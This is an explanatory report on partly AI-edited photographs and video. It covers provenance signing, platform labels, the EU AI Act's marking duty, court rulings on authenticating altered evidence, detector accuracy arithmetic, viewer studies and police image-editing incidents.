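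If someone removes the man from the main photograph, he is still in the reference image. A viewer can find the change by comparing the two, without needing a localizer or an honest list of edits. The comparison would also show side effects elsewhere in the picture, though ordinary processing will cause some differences too.

The comparison is possible only if the person who has the reference image shares it. The feature is opt-in, so most photographs won't have a reference image, and someone who edited a witness out of a photo has good reason to send only the edited version. At launch, Apple didn't offer the feature in China, and users in the EU could view reference images but not capture them.

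A phone can also photograph a doctored picture on a screen. The signature would accurately record the light that reached the sensor, but the man would be missing from both versions. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after the launch. Apple uses a private AI model to check whether raw data has the physical characteristics expected of its sensors, but Gregory found nothing in the technical paper about whether this check also looks for photographs of screens.

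### What phones and platforms record and show

Signing has spread quickly since October 2023, when Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to offer it. Adobe builds Content Credentials into its Creative Cloud programs, and Google uses them in its Pixel camera and photo editor. C2PA has more than 6,000 members and affiliates with working applications, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026. Apple plans to add Google's SynthID watermark to most AI-edited images.

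Much of this information disappears when people share a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a picture strip the credentials. In a 2025 test, Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora and posted it on eight platforms (their article is reprinted in the AI Incident Database). Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-generated, in a notice that was hard to find, according to PodcastVideos' *Platform Transparency Falters*.

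One video is a small sample. In a larger audit in 2025, Indicator, a publication that studies online deception, published 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, posted on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that the results were still inconsistent, with LinkedIn and Pinterest doing best. There was some improvement, though, as LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

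These tests used AI-generated images and videos, not real photographs with one altered region. A platform that recognises the source type for wholly generated pictures might ignore the one for composites, or show the same "AI" label for both. Particle.news' *DHS Confirms AI Video Use*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says Adobe applies its labels primarily to fully AI-generated content. If so, local edits would often go unlabelled even when the system works as intended. An audit could test this by posting three versions of the same photograph, one unedited, one with a dust spot removed and one with a person removed, and recording which label, if any, each receives.

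### The EU's marking duty and its editing exception

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this voluntary practice a legal duty. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way as artificially generated or manipulated. Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning those who use a system professionally rather than for purely personal purposes, to disclose deepfakes. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes manipulated pictures of real people, places or events that would falsely appear authentic, so a news site that published the street scene without the man would probably have to disclose the edit.

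The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). That grace period has ended, so the marking duty now covers older editing tools too.

Article 50(2) exempts AI systems to the extent that they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or don't substantially alter the user's input or its semantics, meaning what it shows. Removing a dust spot should easily qualify. The second exemption shouldn't cover removing the man, because that alters what the picture shows even though it changes few pixels.

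The words "standard editing" are less clear. Phones offer object removal as an everyday clean-up feature, and a provider might argue that this makes it standard. The counterargument is that the exception would then cover many of the edits that deceive people most effectively. The law also requires the provider to judge how an edit affects meaning, although its tool registers only the area the user brushed over. Marking every AI edit is safest for the provider, but then removing a dust spot and removing a witness once again get the same mark.

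The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply with the Act. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. The law firm Reed Smith reports that it has since been formally found adequate. One part covers marking by providers and the other covers labelling by deployers. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* describes a measure under which providers apply an imperceptible watermark. The Commission says the code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act, so following it can't settle what counts as standard editing.

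Neither marking nor labelling has to show where the edit is, so a tool could comply by watermarking its whole output. The duty also doesn't apply to edits made without AI, such as covering the man with a patch of wall copied from the same photograph.

### What defenders say provenance is for

Supporters reply that much of this criticism is based on a misunderstanding of C2PA's purpose. The specification describes an opt-in system and states that it shouldn't judge whether provenance is "good" or "bad". A validator checks only that the statements are well formed, belong to the file and haven't changed. Similarly, the padlock in a web browser shows that the connection to a site is secure, but readers still have to decide whether to believe what they read there.

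Seen this way, a signed editing history mainly helps an honest photographer who wants to prove that the man really was in the doorway. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a report from a provenance summit in Tokyo, Kodera (小寺, 2026) writes that people first expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that its role is shifting towards proving that real footage is real as generated video becomes indistinguishable from it. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*, likewise write that provenance strengthens transparency and accountability but leaves people to decide what to believe.

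This is a fair account of the design, but the standard hasn't always been presented to the public this way. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* says some of the standard's advocates have overstated what it delivers, which could lead policymakers and the public to rely on it too much. The name "Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity" adds to the problem, because the specification defines authenticity as a set of facts that nobody has tampered with, while an ordinary reader would expect it to mean that the picture is true.

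Defenders also hope that a missing record will become suspicious once enough honest pictures have one. Simple arithmetic shows how far away that is. Suppose 1 picture in 1,000 is doctored, doctored pictures never have credentials, and a share *r* of authentic pictures do. The chance that a picture without credentials is doctored is then

P = 0.001 / [0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − r)]

With *r* at 5%, the chance that a picture without credentials has been altered is still about 0.1%, so the missing record provides almost no information. With *r* at 95%, the chance rises to about 2%, so about 98% of the pictures without credentials would still be authentic.

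Some people have good reasons not to sign their images or video. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. During installation, she enters her name, email address and country. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously, but the record that helps prove the footage is real could also reveal who she is.

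## Why is a partly altered picture hard for courts to handle?

Most pictures and recordings reach court without a usable signed history, so the side offering an exhibit must establish what it shows by other means. Lawyers call this authentication. In the *Drake Law Review*, Hruska (2026) describes Iowa's rule, which is analogous to Federal Rule of Evidence 901. It requires the side offering an exhibit to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the exhibit is what that side claims. Hruska stresses that this burden isn't high.

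A judge normally decides only whether a reasonable juror could find that a video is genuine. If so, the jurors see it and decide how much to believe. A claim that someone altered the file doesn't necessarily make the video harder to admit. When a defendant named Talley asked for a stricter technical test for altered recordings, the Iowa Court of Appeals (2024) kept the state's usual test, which is whether a recording is accurate and trustworthy, and repeated that "the foundational bar is low".

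Someone who saw the event can meet this standard by testifying that the video shows it accurately. Many courts also accept circumstantial evidence, such as a distinctive room or a recognizable person. These methods are quick and inexpensive, and they work well when the main danger is that someone has submitted a recording of the wrong place or day.

### What a witness can truthfully recognize

Suppose a shop manager is shown a surveillance frame from which someone has removed the cashier. She can truthfully say that the frame shows her shop and counter from the camera above the door. But if she wasn't there that evening, she can't say whether anyone was standing at the register, which is the only thing the edit changed.

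A likelihood ratio shows why her testimony helps so little. It compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two explanations:

LR = P(evidence if the first is true) / P(evidence if the second is true)

Assume that a genuine recording matches the real shop 99% of the time, and that a wholly synthetic one by somebody who had never seen the shop matches it 1% of the time. A match is then 99 times as likely for the genuine recording, which is strong evidence against a synthetic one. But a local edit of a genuine recording also matches 99% of the time. The ratio is 1, so the match provides no evidence either way. (A forger with photographs of the shop could give them to a generator, so matching surroundings are becoming weaker evidence against wholly synthetic pictures too.)

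A wholly synthetic exhibit also lacks an original. No camera recorded the scene, there is no earlier or later footage, and anyone who was there may contradict it. According to a 2026 appellate opinion on FindLaw, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025) was apparently one of the first cases in which a trial court faced deepfake video evidence. The California trial judge found that a video of a supposed witness was fake and ended the lawsuit as a sanction. A locally edited picture or video does have an original, and finding it would usually settle the matter, but the person who made the edit may have the only copy.

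### Two courts, two answers

New York's highest court faced this problem in February 2026 in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, with Wilson (2026) writing for a 4–3 majority. A family court had found that a mother failed to protect her children, relying entirely on three videos that appeared to show her partner sexually abusing her teenage daughter. The FBI had found the videos on the computer of a man who said he had hacked a security camera in 2019. He had cut the clips from a longer feed that nobody recovered, and agents found them about two and a half years later.

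An investigator testified that the family's living room matched the one in the videos, and the mother had identified her partner and daughter in screenshots. An FBI agent said he had noticed no signs of tampering, but nobody asked him whether he had looked for any or used a forensic tool.

The majority held that the family court should not have admitted the videos. It relied on *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 ruling that an officer's testimony about a grocery store's layout was not enough to justify admitting a video of a robbery there. Wilson reasoned that deepfakes have made matching a video to real-life details more suspect, because most fabricated videos start from real places and people and change only selected pieces. In his view, a few matching details don't establish that the disputed events took place. He added that the ruling did not mean the videos were false.

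The dissenting judges noted that police had found, in a locked bedroom with no camera, objects that appear in the abusive parts of the videos. A hacker who had watched only the living room would have had no obvious way to know about them. These objects are much better evidence than a matching couch because they concern the disputed content, yet the majority treated both as mere matching details. In one video, the partner also asked about an injection, and records showed that the girl had recently been vaccinated. That makes an invented conversation very unlikely, but a real conversation could still accompany falsified footage.

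Judge Singas argued in her dissent that the technology available in 2019 and 2022 could not have produced such videos. The majority disputed this and considered it irrelevant anyway, because the county had the burden of showing that the videos were reliable. The same argument can't be made about a recording from 2026.

The dissents also objected that a witness to authenticate such a video could be hard to find. An abuser won't authenticate a video of his own crime, a hacker has little reason to, and a court shouldn't force the child to. That leaves experts, and according to a 2020 article Judge Troutman cited, "only a handful" were qualified to assess deepfakes. She also feared that anyone facing a damaging video could now suggest, without evidence, that it was fake, an example of the liar's dividend.

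Iowa's Supreme Court reached a different result in *State v. Amyda*. According to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026), a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, clothes and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that recorded the video and could not trace the file's history.

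The defendant argued that only someone who had witnessed the events or could explain how the recording was made could authenticate it. He also invoked the best-evidence rule, which can require an original when there is a genuine question about its authenticity. His lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court held that the woman's detailed testimony was enough to authenticate the video and that speculation did not raise a genuine question. It ruled unanimously on 9 October 2026, according to the Iowa appellate blog On Brief.

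The woman had been asleep, so she could identify the scene but not confirm from memory what happened in it. In another case, an editor might have added the tattoo, and a witness would still truthfully recognize it. Nothing in *Amyda* suggested such an edit, though. If the mere possibility were enough to exclude a video, hardly any recording without an eyewitness could be used.

The facts of the two cases also differ. In New York, a stranger facing prosecution had selected and cut the clips, and the county relied on officials with no connection to the household. In Iowa, the victim herself gave the identifying details. The courts disagree mainly about who has to act first. Under *Amyda*, the challenger must give a specific reason for doubt, while under *M.S.*, the side offering the video must address doubts that arise from the video's history.

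### Accepting part of a recording

A court can sometimes accept one part of a video and not another. In *State v. Manning*, an officer had recorded a petrol station's surveillance video with his body camera. The station later sent police the wrong section of the original, and the detective noticed too late to get the right one, according to the opinion on FindLaw. According to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the officer's testimony alone could not authenticate the copy. The victim's testimony authenticated it, but only up to when he hit the ground for the second time.

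The court allowed the copy because nobody seriously disputed its content and the State had explained why the original was missing. But the same copy would be close to the worst case for a forensic examiner, because it is a recording of a screen.

A court can easily stop a video at a particular second, but it is much harder to separate the parts of a single frame that a witness can vouch for from the rest. A driver shown a dashcam still may remember the junction, the weather and both cars but not have noticed the colour of the traffic light. Her testimony would probably get the whole picture admitted, and the jury might then assume she had confirmed the colour of the light too.

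Some misleading edits raise no authentication problem. In *State v. Amisi*, which Justia summarizes, jurors saw genuine body-camera footage of a driver agreeing to a breath test. The edited video then jumped to his arrest for drunk driving, strongly implying that he had failed the test. The Iowa Supreme Court found that the cut broke the rule against unfairly prejudicial evidence, but that the error was harmless. Every frame was authentic, so a localizer searching for altered pixels would have found nothing.

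### When the alteration is disclosed

In *State v. Horcasitas*, the court knew which part of the video was synthetic. Gabriel Horcasitas fatally shot Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI version of her brother forgave Horcasitas. The video also contained real footage of Pelkey. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the video's opening, where the AI version says it was "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile.

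The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the manslaughter conviction on 30 September 2026 but vacated the 10.5-year sentence. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the court accepted the genuine footage. The court rejected the synthetic part because it presented the sister's imagined words as coming directly from her brother, and disclosing the use of AI did not fix this problem.

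The trial judge knew the video was artificial, but he called it genuine and spoke of the victim's "obvious forgiveness", according to passages from the opinion quoted in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026). The appeals court could not determine exactly how the video affected the sentence, but concluded that the judge's reliance on it had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. It contrasted the video with photographs from an earlier murder case, which showed a dead officer's children at his grave. Those photographs were also emotional, but they showed something that had happened.

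*Horcasitas* is a ruling about due process at sentencing, and no jury saw the video, so it doesn't set a test for authenticating trial exhibits. The court could tell the real material from the synthetic because the family was open about combining them. When an edit is concealed, nobody tells the court which parts are synthetic. The case also suggests that knowing this may not be enough, since an experienced judge gave weight to statements he knew the victim had never made.

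In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder trial, the defence offered an AI-enhanced phone video of a shooting outside a bar. An editor had sharpened and enlarged the video with commercial software. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the source, so the software had calculated at least 15 of every 16. Like other super-resolution software, it generates the added detail, which may include the edge of a hand or an object that the camera never resolved.

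The judge excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts ask whether the relevant experts generally accept a new scientific method, and the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts accepted this one. The judge was also concerned that the trial would turn into a dispute about how the software worked. Excluding the enhancement did not deprive the jury of the recording, because the source video was available. An enhanced copy with no source would be much harder to deal with, because nobody could check which details the software had added.

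### Proposed federal rules

US rule-makers have drafted two changes, which address different problems. Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that is acknowledged to be machine-generated, such as an automated analysis. Such evidence would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony if one side offered it without an expert witness. The rule could apply to a detector's score that a lawyer printed out and handed to the court, but it would not establish whether a disputed photograph is genuine.

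Draft Rule 901(c) addresses suspected fakes. Singas quotes a November 2025 version in her dissent in *M.S.* The challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the exhibit "in whole or in part". Only then would the other side have to show that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic.

This is close to the approach in *Amyda*. The draft would prevent a party from delaying a trial merely by saying that deepfakes exist, and the words "in part" explicitly include local edits. But it applies only to fabrication by generative AI, so a copy-move edit that hid the cashier would not trigger it. The first step could also be unfair to a challenger who has only a compressed copy while the other side holds the original.

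Neither rule is in force as of December 2026. Rule 707 was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Even if it passed every later stage, it could not take effect before December 2027. Rule 901(c) was still a working draft in November 2025. For now, federal judges have to handle suspected edits under the existing rules.

### How much a detector's flag is worth

A challenger might try to meet the first step of the draft rule by running the exhibit through a detector. In 2026 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR released its Synthetic Evidence Corpus, a set of 720 authentic images and 785 altered or fabricated ones for testing how well detectors work on legal evidence. The best detector caught 47% of the manipulated images and wrongly flagged 22% of the authentic ones.

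The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore 0.47/0.22, or about 2.1. Suppose the other evidence in a case suggests a 5% chance of manipulation. The odds are then 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives about 0.112, which is a probability of 0.112/1.112, or about 10%.

Counting files gives the same answer. Among 1,000 exhibits of which 50 are manipulated, the detector would correctly flag about 24 and wrongly flag 209. About nine in ten flags would be false. An unflagged exhibit would hardly be safer than before, because the likelihood ratio for no flag is 0.53/0.78, or 0.68:

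| Suspicion before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 35% | 15% |
| 50% | 68% | 40% |

A flag from this detector makes manipulation more likely than not only if the chance of manipulation was already about 32% or higher before the test. Courts don't normally calculate this way, but the arithmetic is a good reason for a judge not to treat a flag alone as enough for the first step of Rule 901(c), and an equally good reason not to let the other side present a clean result as proof of authenticity.

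A flag could be even weaker evidence of a local edit. The 47% figure combines three kinds of manipulation, and wholly synthetic pictures are usually easier to detect. If, for illustration, a third of the manipulated images were wholly synthetic and the detector caught 90% of those, it would have caught only about 26% of the rest. The likelihood ratio for the rest would be about 1.2, and a flag would raise a 5% suspicion to just 6%.

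CIFAR also tested only whole-image detectors, which are poorly suited to spliced edits. A localizer might do better, and its mask would let the court ask a specific question, such as whether a person had stood in that doorway. Before relying on the mask, the court would need to know how often the localizer marks areas of that size in authentic exhibits.

A detector that misses most edits can still produce meaningful flags if it rarely flags authentic images. In the experiment by Nebioglu and colleagues, Hive Moderation caught only about 10% of spliced edits, but it flagged about 1% or less of authentic photographs. That gives a likelihood ratio of at least about 10, which would raise a 5% probability of splicing to about 35%. However, those photographs had all gone through the same JPEG compression, while court exhibits have been processed in far more varied ways.

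Running several detectors doesn't solve the problem unless their errors are independent. Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.1, would raise a 5% suspicion to about 19%. If both detectors react to the same harmless enhancement, the second flag adds almost no evidence.

### What an examiner can add

An examiner can investigate a file's history as well as its pixels. The best starting point is the device that made the recording, which may still hold the untouched file, a smaller preview or other recordings from the same evening. An examiner can also use the camera to estimate its PRNU, and a phone may keep records of when the owner opened or exported a picture. In *M.S.*, police had obtained the partner's computers and cameras, but the county offered no evidence from them.

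Metadata can include the time of capture, the camera model and the program that last saved the file. Programs can rewrite these fields, and messaging apps often delete them, so missing metadata is weak evidence of an edit. Contradictory metadata is more informative. For example, if the stated phone model had not been released by the stated date, at least one entry must be false. If a C2PA manifest survives, it adds a signature to such entries.

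File structure means the way a program arranges the parts of a file. Two programs can save identical pixels with different JPEG rounding tables, previews or metadata order, and video files vary in similar ways. An examiner can compare the questioned file with others from the same phone model and software version. If the structure matches a desktop editor instead, the file is not a direct camera original, whatever the person who supplied it says. This doesn't show which pixels changed, because merely cropping or brightening the picture would leave much the same structure.

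These checks depend on collecting evidence early and completely. The police-training company Lexipol responded to *M.S.* by telling officers that provenance, chain of custody, metadata and original devices all matter. A chain of custody records who held a file and when, but it usually starts when police collect the file. In *M.S.*, the county could account for the videos after the FBI recovered them, but the doubts were about the years before that. Similarly, a hash calculated on the day of collection can rule out later changes but not earlier ones.

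When the disputed file is inconclusive, other recordings can settle whether it was altered. The full surveillance recording might show the cashier walking to the register seconds before the altered frame. A second camera, a passer-by's phone or a neighbouring shop's system would show the same moment from another angle, and a forger would have to change each of them consistently. Sales records can also help. If the register recorded a sale under the cashier's login at the time of a frame that shows nobody there, an investigator has reason to doubt the frame, even if compression has erased the traces of editing.

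## Do viewers notice small edits, and do such edits weaken belief in real pictures?

People see most pictures in a feed and quickly decide whether to believe them. Most never reach a forensic examiner or a court. When researchers ask viewers to look for edits, the viewers catch some but also reject many authentic photographs.

### What viewers caught

Nebioglu and colleagues tested 153 people in ten countries on pictures from their Inpainting Exchange experiment, which pairs fully regenerated edits with spliced versions of the same edits. Each person judged 20 pictures, one at a time, as real or AI-edited, without a time limit or feedback. Viewers correctly judged 71.6% of authentic photographs, 63.8% of regenerated edits and 56.2% of spliced edits.

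The researchers describe 56.2% as close to guessing. That would be true if viewers had also called about half of the authentic photographs edited, but they did so for only 28.4%. A spliced edit was therefore about twice as likely as an authentic photograph to be called edited. The usual measure for such a task is

d′ = z(share of edits caught) − z(share of authentic pictures wrongly flagged)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The viewers scored 0.92 on regenerated edits and 0.73 on spliced ones, so restoring the original background cost them about a fifth of their ability to tell edited from authentic.

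The paper also argues that people and machines fail together, because detectors' accuracy falls to about 55% on the spliced edits. But that figure averages accuracy on authentic and edited pictures, and the viewers' equivalent average is about 64%. The viewers caught far more spliced edits than the two commercial services but also wrongly flagged far more authentic photographs, so a viewer's suspicion is much weaker evidence of editing than a flag from either service.

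### Why the drop was concentrated on faces

To explain the difference between the two kinds of edit, the researchers looked at pictures in which the edit did not touch the part that draws the eye. The table shows the share of edits that viewers caught:

| Pictures | Eye-catching content outside the edit | Regenerated | Spliced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Faces | 70.6% | 55.1% | 15.5 points |
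| Cityscapes | Signs and other text | 61.7% | 56.5% | 5.2 points |
| SUN-RGBD (indoor scenes) | None | 57.9% | 57.3% | 0.6 points |

In a regenerated edit, the autoencoder redraws the face even when the user changed only something beside it. A face-recognition network gave the original and redrawn faces a similarity of 0.912, where identical faces score 1. People are very good at reading faces, so a slightly distorted eye can make the whole picture look wrong. Splicing puts the original face back and removes that clue. Slight distortions do little visible damage to an indoor scene without a face, and the 0.6-point drop there was not statistically significant.

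Another comparison supports this explanation. In the quarter of regenerated pictures with the least visible background changes, viewers caught 57.4% of the edits, about the same share as in spliced pictures.

Many people who correctly flagged a regenerated portrait had therefore probably noticed a side effect rather than the edit itself. They would have been right that the picture was altered, but would not have known which part was false. The paper attributes viewers' remaining ability to detect spliced edits to faces, but its figures don't support this, because faces scored lowest of the three groups after splicing.

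### Finding the altered region

Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark*, asked 42 people to draw a box around anything that looked inpainted. The test had 1,000 pictures, half of them unaltered. GPT-4o, a language model that can compare images, had already sorted the edits. It labelled an edit "deceiving" if, shown the edited picture beside the original, it picked the edited one as authentic or could not choose between them.

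Viewers recognised 74% of the unconvincing edits but only 35% of the deceiving ones. Their boxes had an average IoU of 0.40 on unconvincing edits and 0.13 on deceiving ones, so a typical box on a deceiving edit barely overlapped it, if at all. The 35% was still probably better than guessing, since the overall accuracy of 67% implies that viewers wrongly flagged only about 10% to 20% of the unaltered photographs.

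TruFor, used without retraining, also recognised 35% of the deceiving edits. After training on the same dataset, it recognised 99%.

### Local edits and wholly synthetic pictures in one test

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 answers that 12,500 players gave in a Microsoft online quiz during one week in August 2024. The quiz allows a direct comparison because each game showed 15 pictures drawn at random from authentic photographs, wholly synthetic images and photographs with one inpainted object.

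Players recognised 63% of the AI pictures. The rate fell below 50% only for inpainted photographs and for faces from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator. Pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were easier. Roca and colleagues suggest that people have learned to recognise the polished style of these well-known generators. A photograph with one new object keeps the ordinary look of the original.

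The edits in the inpainted pictures were also unusually subtle. A program picked an object, a language model described it, and Stable Diffusion XL generated a replacement from the description. A parked car would typically become another parked car, so viewers had nothing implausible to notice. An edit that puts a weapon in someone's hand might attract more attention.

The researchers warn that they did not match the pictures across generators, so their choice of images could explain part of the gap. A score below 50% doesn't mean players did worse than guessing. The published totals imply that they called about 40% of authentic photographs AI-generated, so they may still have flagged inpainted pictures slightly more often than real ones.

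Comparing separate studies is even less reliable, because the choice of pictures strongly affects the results. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people averaged 54% accuracy on authentic photographs and carefully selected Midjourney pictures. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised 76% of the AI images, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32% to 99%.

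Newer generators may also have made wholly synthetic pictures as hard to notice as small edits. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 people on photographs of the kind used in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, along with wholly synthetic copies. Accuracy was 64.8% overall, but 48.5% on pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image and 51.0% on those from FLUX.2 [max]. The viewer studies of local edits used much older models, so they support the claim that small edits were harder to notice than typical synthetic pictures in 2024, but can't establish that they still are.

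### Edited pictures and memory

An edit that viewers miss can also change what they remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people photographs and, after an unrelated task, showed them either the same photographs again or altered versions. People who saw AI-edited versions reported more false memories of the originals. The effect was strongest among people who saw short AI videos made from the edited photographs. They had about twice as many false memories as people who saw the originals again, and were more confident in those memories.

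This matters for eyewitnesses because a driver who sees a doctored still of a junction before giving a statement might later sincerely remember the wrong traffic light. However, the experiment tested memory for photographs, and someone who was at an event has other memories to draw on. It also had no group that saw wholly synthetic pictures of something else, so it can't show whether partial edits distort memory more than complete fakes do.

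### Altered photographs from official sources

On 24 June 2026, the Vancouver Police Department posted a picture of seized drugs and cash on social media. The picture had a "made with AI" label on X but not on Facebook. *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash* (Steacy, 2026) reports that some $50 bills in the picture appeared to be marked "20". One commenter asked, "Hey so are we faking evidence now?"

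A police spokesperson told CTV News that the department had used software to remove the names of the accused. The department deleted the edited picture and posted the original, cropped to leave the names out. Cropping at the start would have protected the same people without changing anything else. The department did not answer questions about whether it had an AI policy or whether using AI could undermine public trust.

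Saleem (2026), in *Vancouver Police Just Swapped Their AI-Edited Drug Bust Photos For New Ones*, reports that scepticism continued after police replaced the photos, and quotes an X user who asked whether police were now claiming that this was the "real" photo. One post establishes that someone still had doubts, but not how common such doubts were or how long they lasted.

The label was accurate, but it omitted that the edit was meant to hide names and that the seizure was real. A reader could easily take "made with AI" to mean the whole scene was invented. The altered banknotes also gave people good reason to distrust the explanation, because removing names should not have changed the money.

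In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of a recovered bass guitar, described as a Fender worth NZ$4,299. The headstock in the picture carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and commenters mocked the valuation. *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written News Wire article drawing on reporting by the public broadcaster RNZ, says that a staff member had used AI to sharpen a blurry picture. The shop manager confirmed that the instrument was a Fender.

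Police called the photograph "genuine" but said that using AI to improve its focus went against their processes. Both parts can be true, since the guitar, the shop and the people were real. But the software had invented the logo, which readers needed to judge the claim. Nobody seems to have intended the false detail, just as in Westbrook, where ChatGPT garbled the packaging in a photograph of seized drugs.

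In January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The official White House account then posted a realistic altered version in which she was crying. Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials defended the post and mocked its critics. Anyone could compare the two versions because the original was already public. The altered version still showed the arrest but changed how Levy Armstrong appeared to respond to it.

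Michael Spikes, a media literacy researcher at Northwestern University, told the AP that such posts erode the trust people should be able to have in the government. Republican communications consultant Zach Henry said that people who spend a lot of time online would instantly recognise the picture as a meme, but older relatives might not. Neither claim is based on a measurement of what viewers believed.

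### The liar's dividend

If people know that convincing edits exist, someone shown in a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. The claim can work without proof of editing if it makes the audience uncertain enough.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about a real political scandal and then saw a response attributed to the politician, such as a false dismissal or an apology. When participants had only read about the scandal, false dismissals raised support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did. When they had watched video of it, the dismissals had little or no effect. The dismissals did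 not reduce general trust in the media.

Given the result for video, we shouldn't assume that every denial works. But the experiments were done before realistic AI video was widely available, and viewers may now find it easier to believe that a video is fake. The experiments also tested denials of a whole story. A politician caught on camera could instead deny one detail, for example by saying that the room and the conversation are real but somebody added the cash on the table. This denial doesn't conflict with anything else in the video, so it might persuade more people. Researchers could easily test this by showing everyone the same authentic clip and varying only whether the politician denies all of it or one detail.

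In an older experiment, *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) showed about 2,000 people in the UK a video of Barack Obama in which his mouth movements had been replaced. The video was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and uncertain viewers had less trust in news on social media. The video was a localized edit by the definition used here, but the experiment did not compare it with a wholly synthetic one.

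### Do partial edits do more harm than complete fakes?

Small edits plausibly weaken belief in real pictures. People who learn that a picture is wholly synthetic can discard it and keep believing other photographs of the event, but if only part of a real picture is false, they have to decide whether to believe the rest. In Vancouver, the drugs and cash had been on the table, but the altered banknotes cast doubt on both them and the replacement photograph.

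It is also reasonable to think that complete fakes do more harm than partial edits. A partial edit usually has an original, and publishing that original can show exactly what changed. A complete fake can show an event that never happened, which may do more damage than a wrong logo on a guitar. The source of an image may matter more than how much of it is fake, because people expect police photographs to be accurate and might react as badly to a wholly synthetic one as to an edited one.

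None of these studies or incidents can settle the question. The viewer studies measured whether people noticed edits, not how noticing affected their trust. The police cases have no comparison group, and people who comment on a post are not a representative sample of those who saw it. A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to see an authentic, partly edited or synthetic photograph, tell them which kind they had seen, and then measure how much they believed a new authentic photograph from the same source.

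### How visual investigators check a picture

Journalists who verify pictures usually start by searching for earlier copies. They then compare buildings and road markings with maps or satellite images to find the location, and use shadows, weather and other footage to estimate the time. Where possible, they also contact the person who took the picture.

Searching for earlier copies is especially useful for a local edit, because the unaltered picture may already be online, as it was in the White House case. Confirming the location is much less useful. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which summarises interviews by the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that verification specialist Henk van Ess describes "hybrid AI" images that are almost entirely authentic, such as a photograph of a soldier with a different badge on the uniform. The street, the weather and the soldier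 in such a photograph would all pass the usual checks.

An investigator therefore has to check the badge separately, for instance by finding another photograph of the same soldier on the same day. Van Ess recommends combining such detective work with automated detectors, and warns that relying on either alone will probably fail. A localizer that marked the badge would give the investigator a specific detail to look for in other pictures, but the search would be worthwhile even if it marked nothing.

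That search is becoming harder in some places. Alison Killing of the Financial Times said that far less open-source footage is coming out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. With fewer independent views of an event, an investigator may confirm where a photograph was taken but have nothing to check the disputed detail against.
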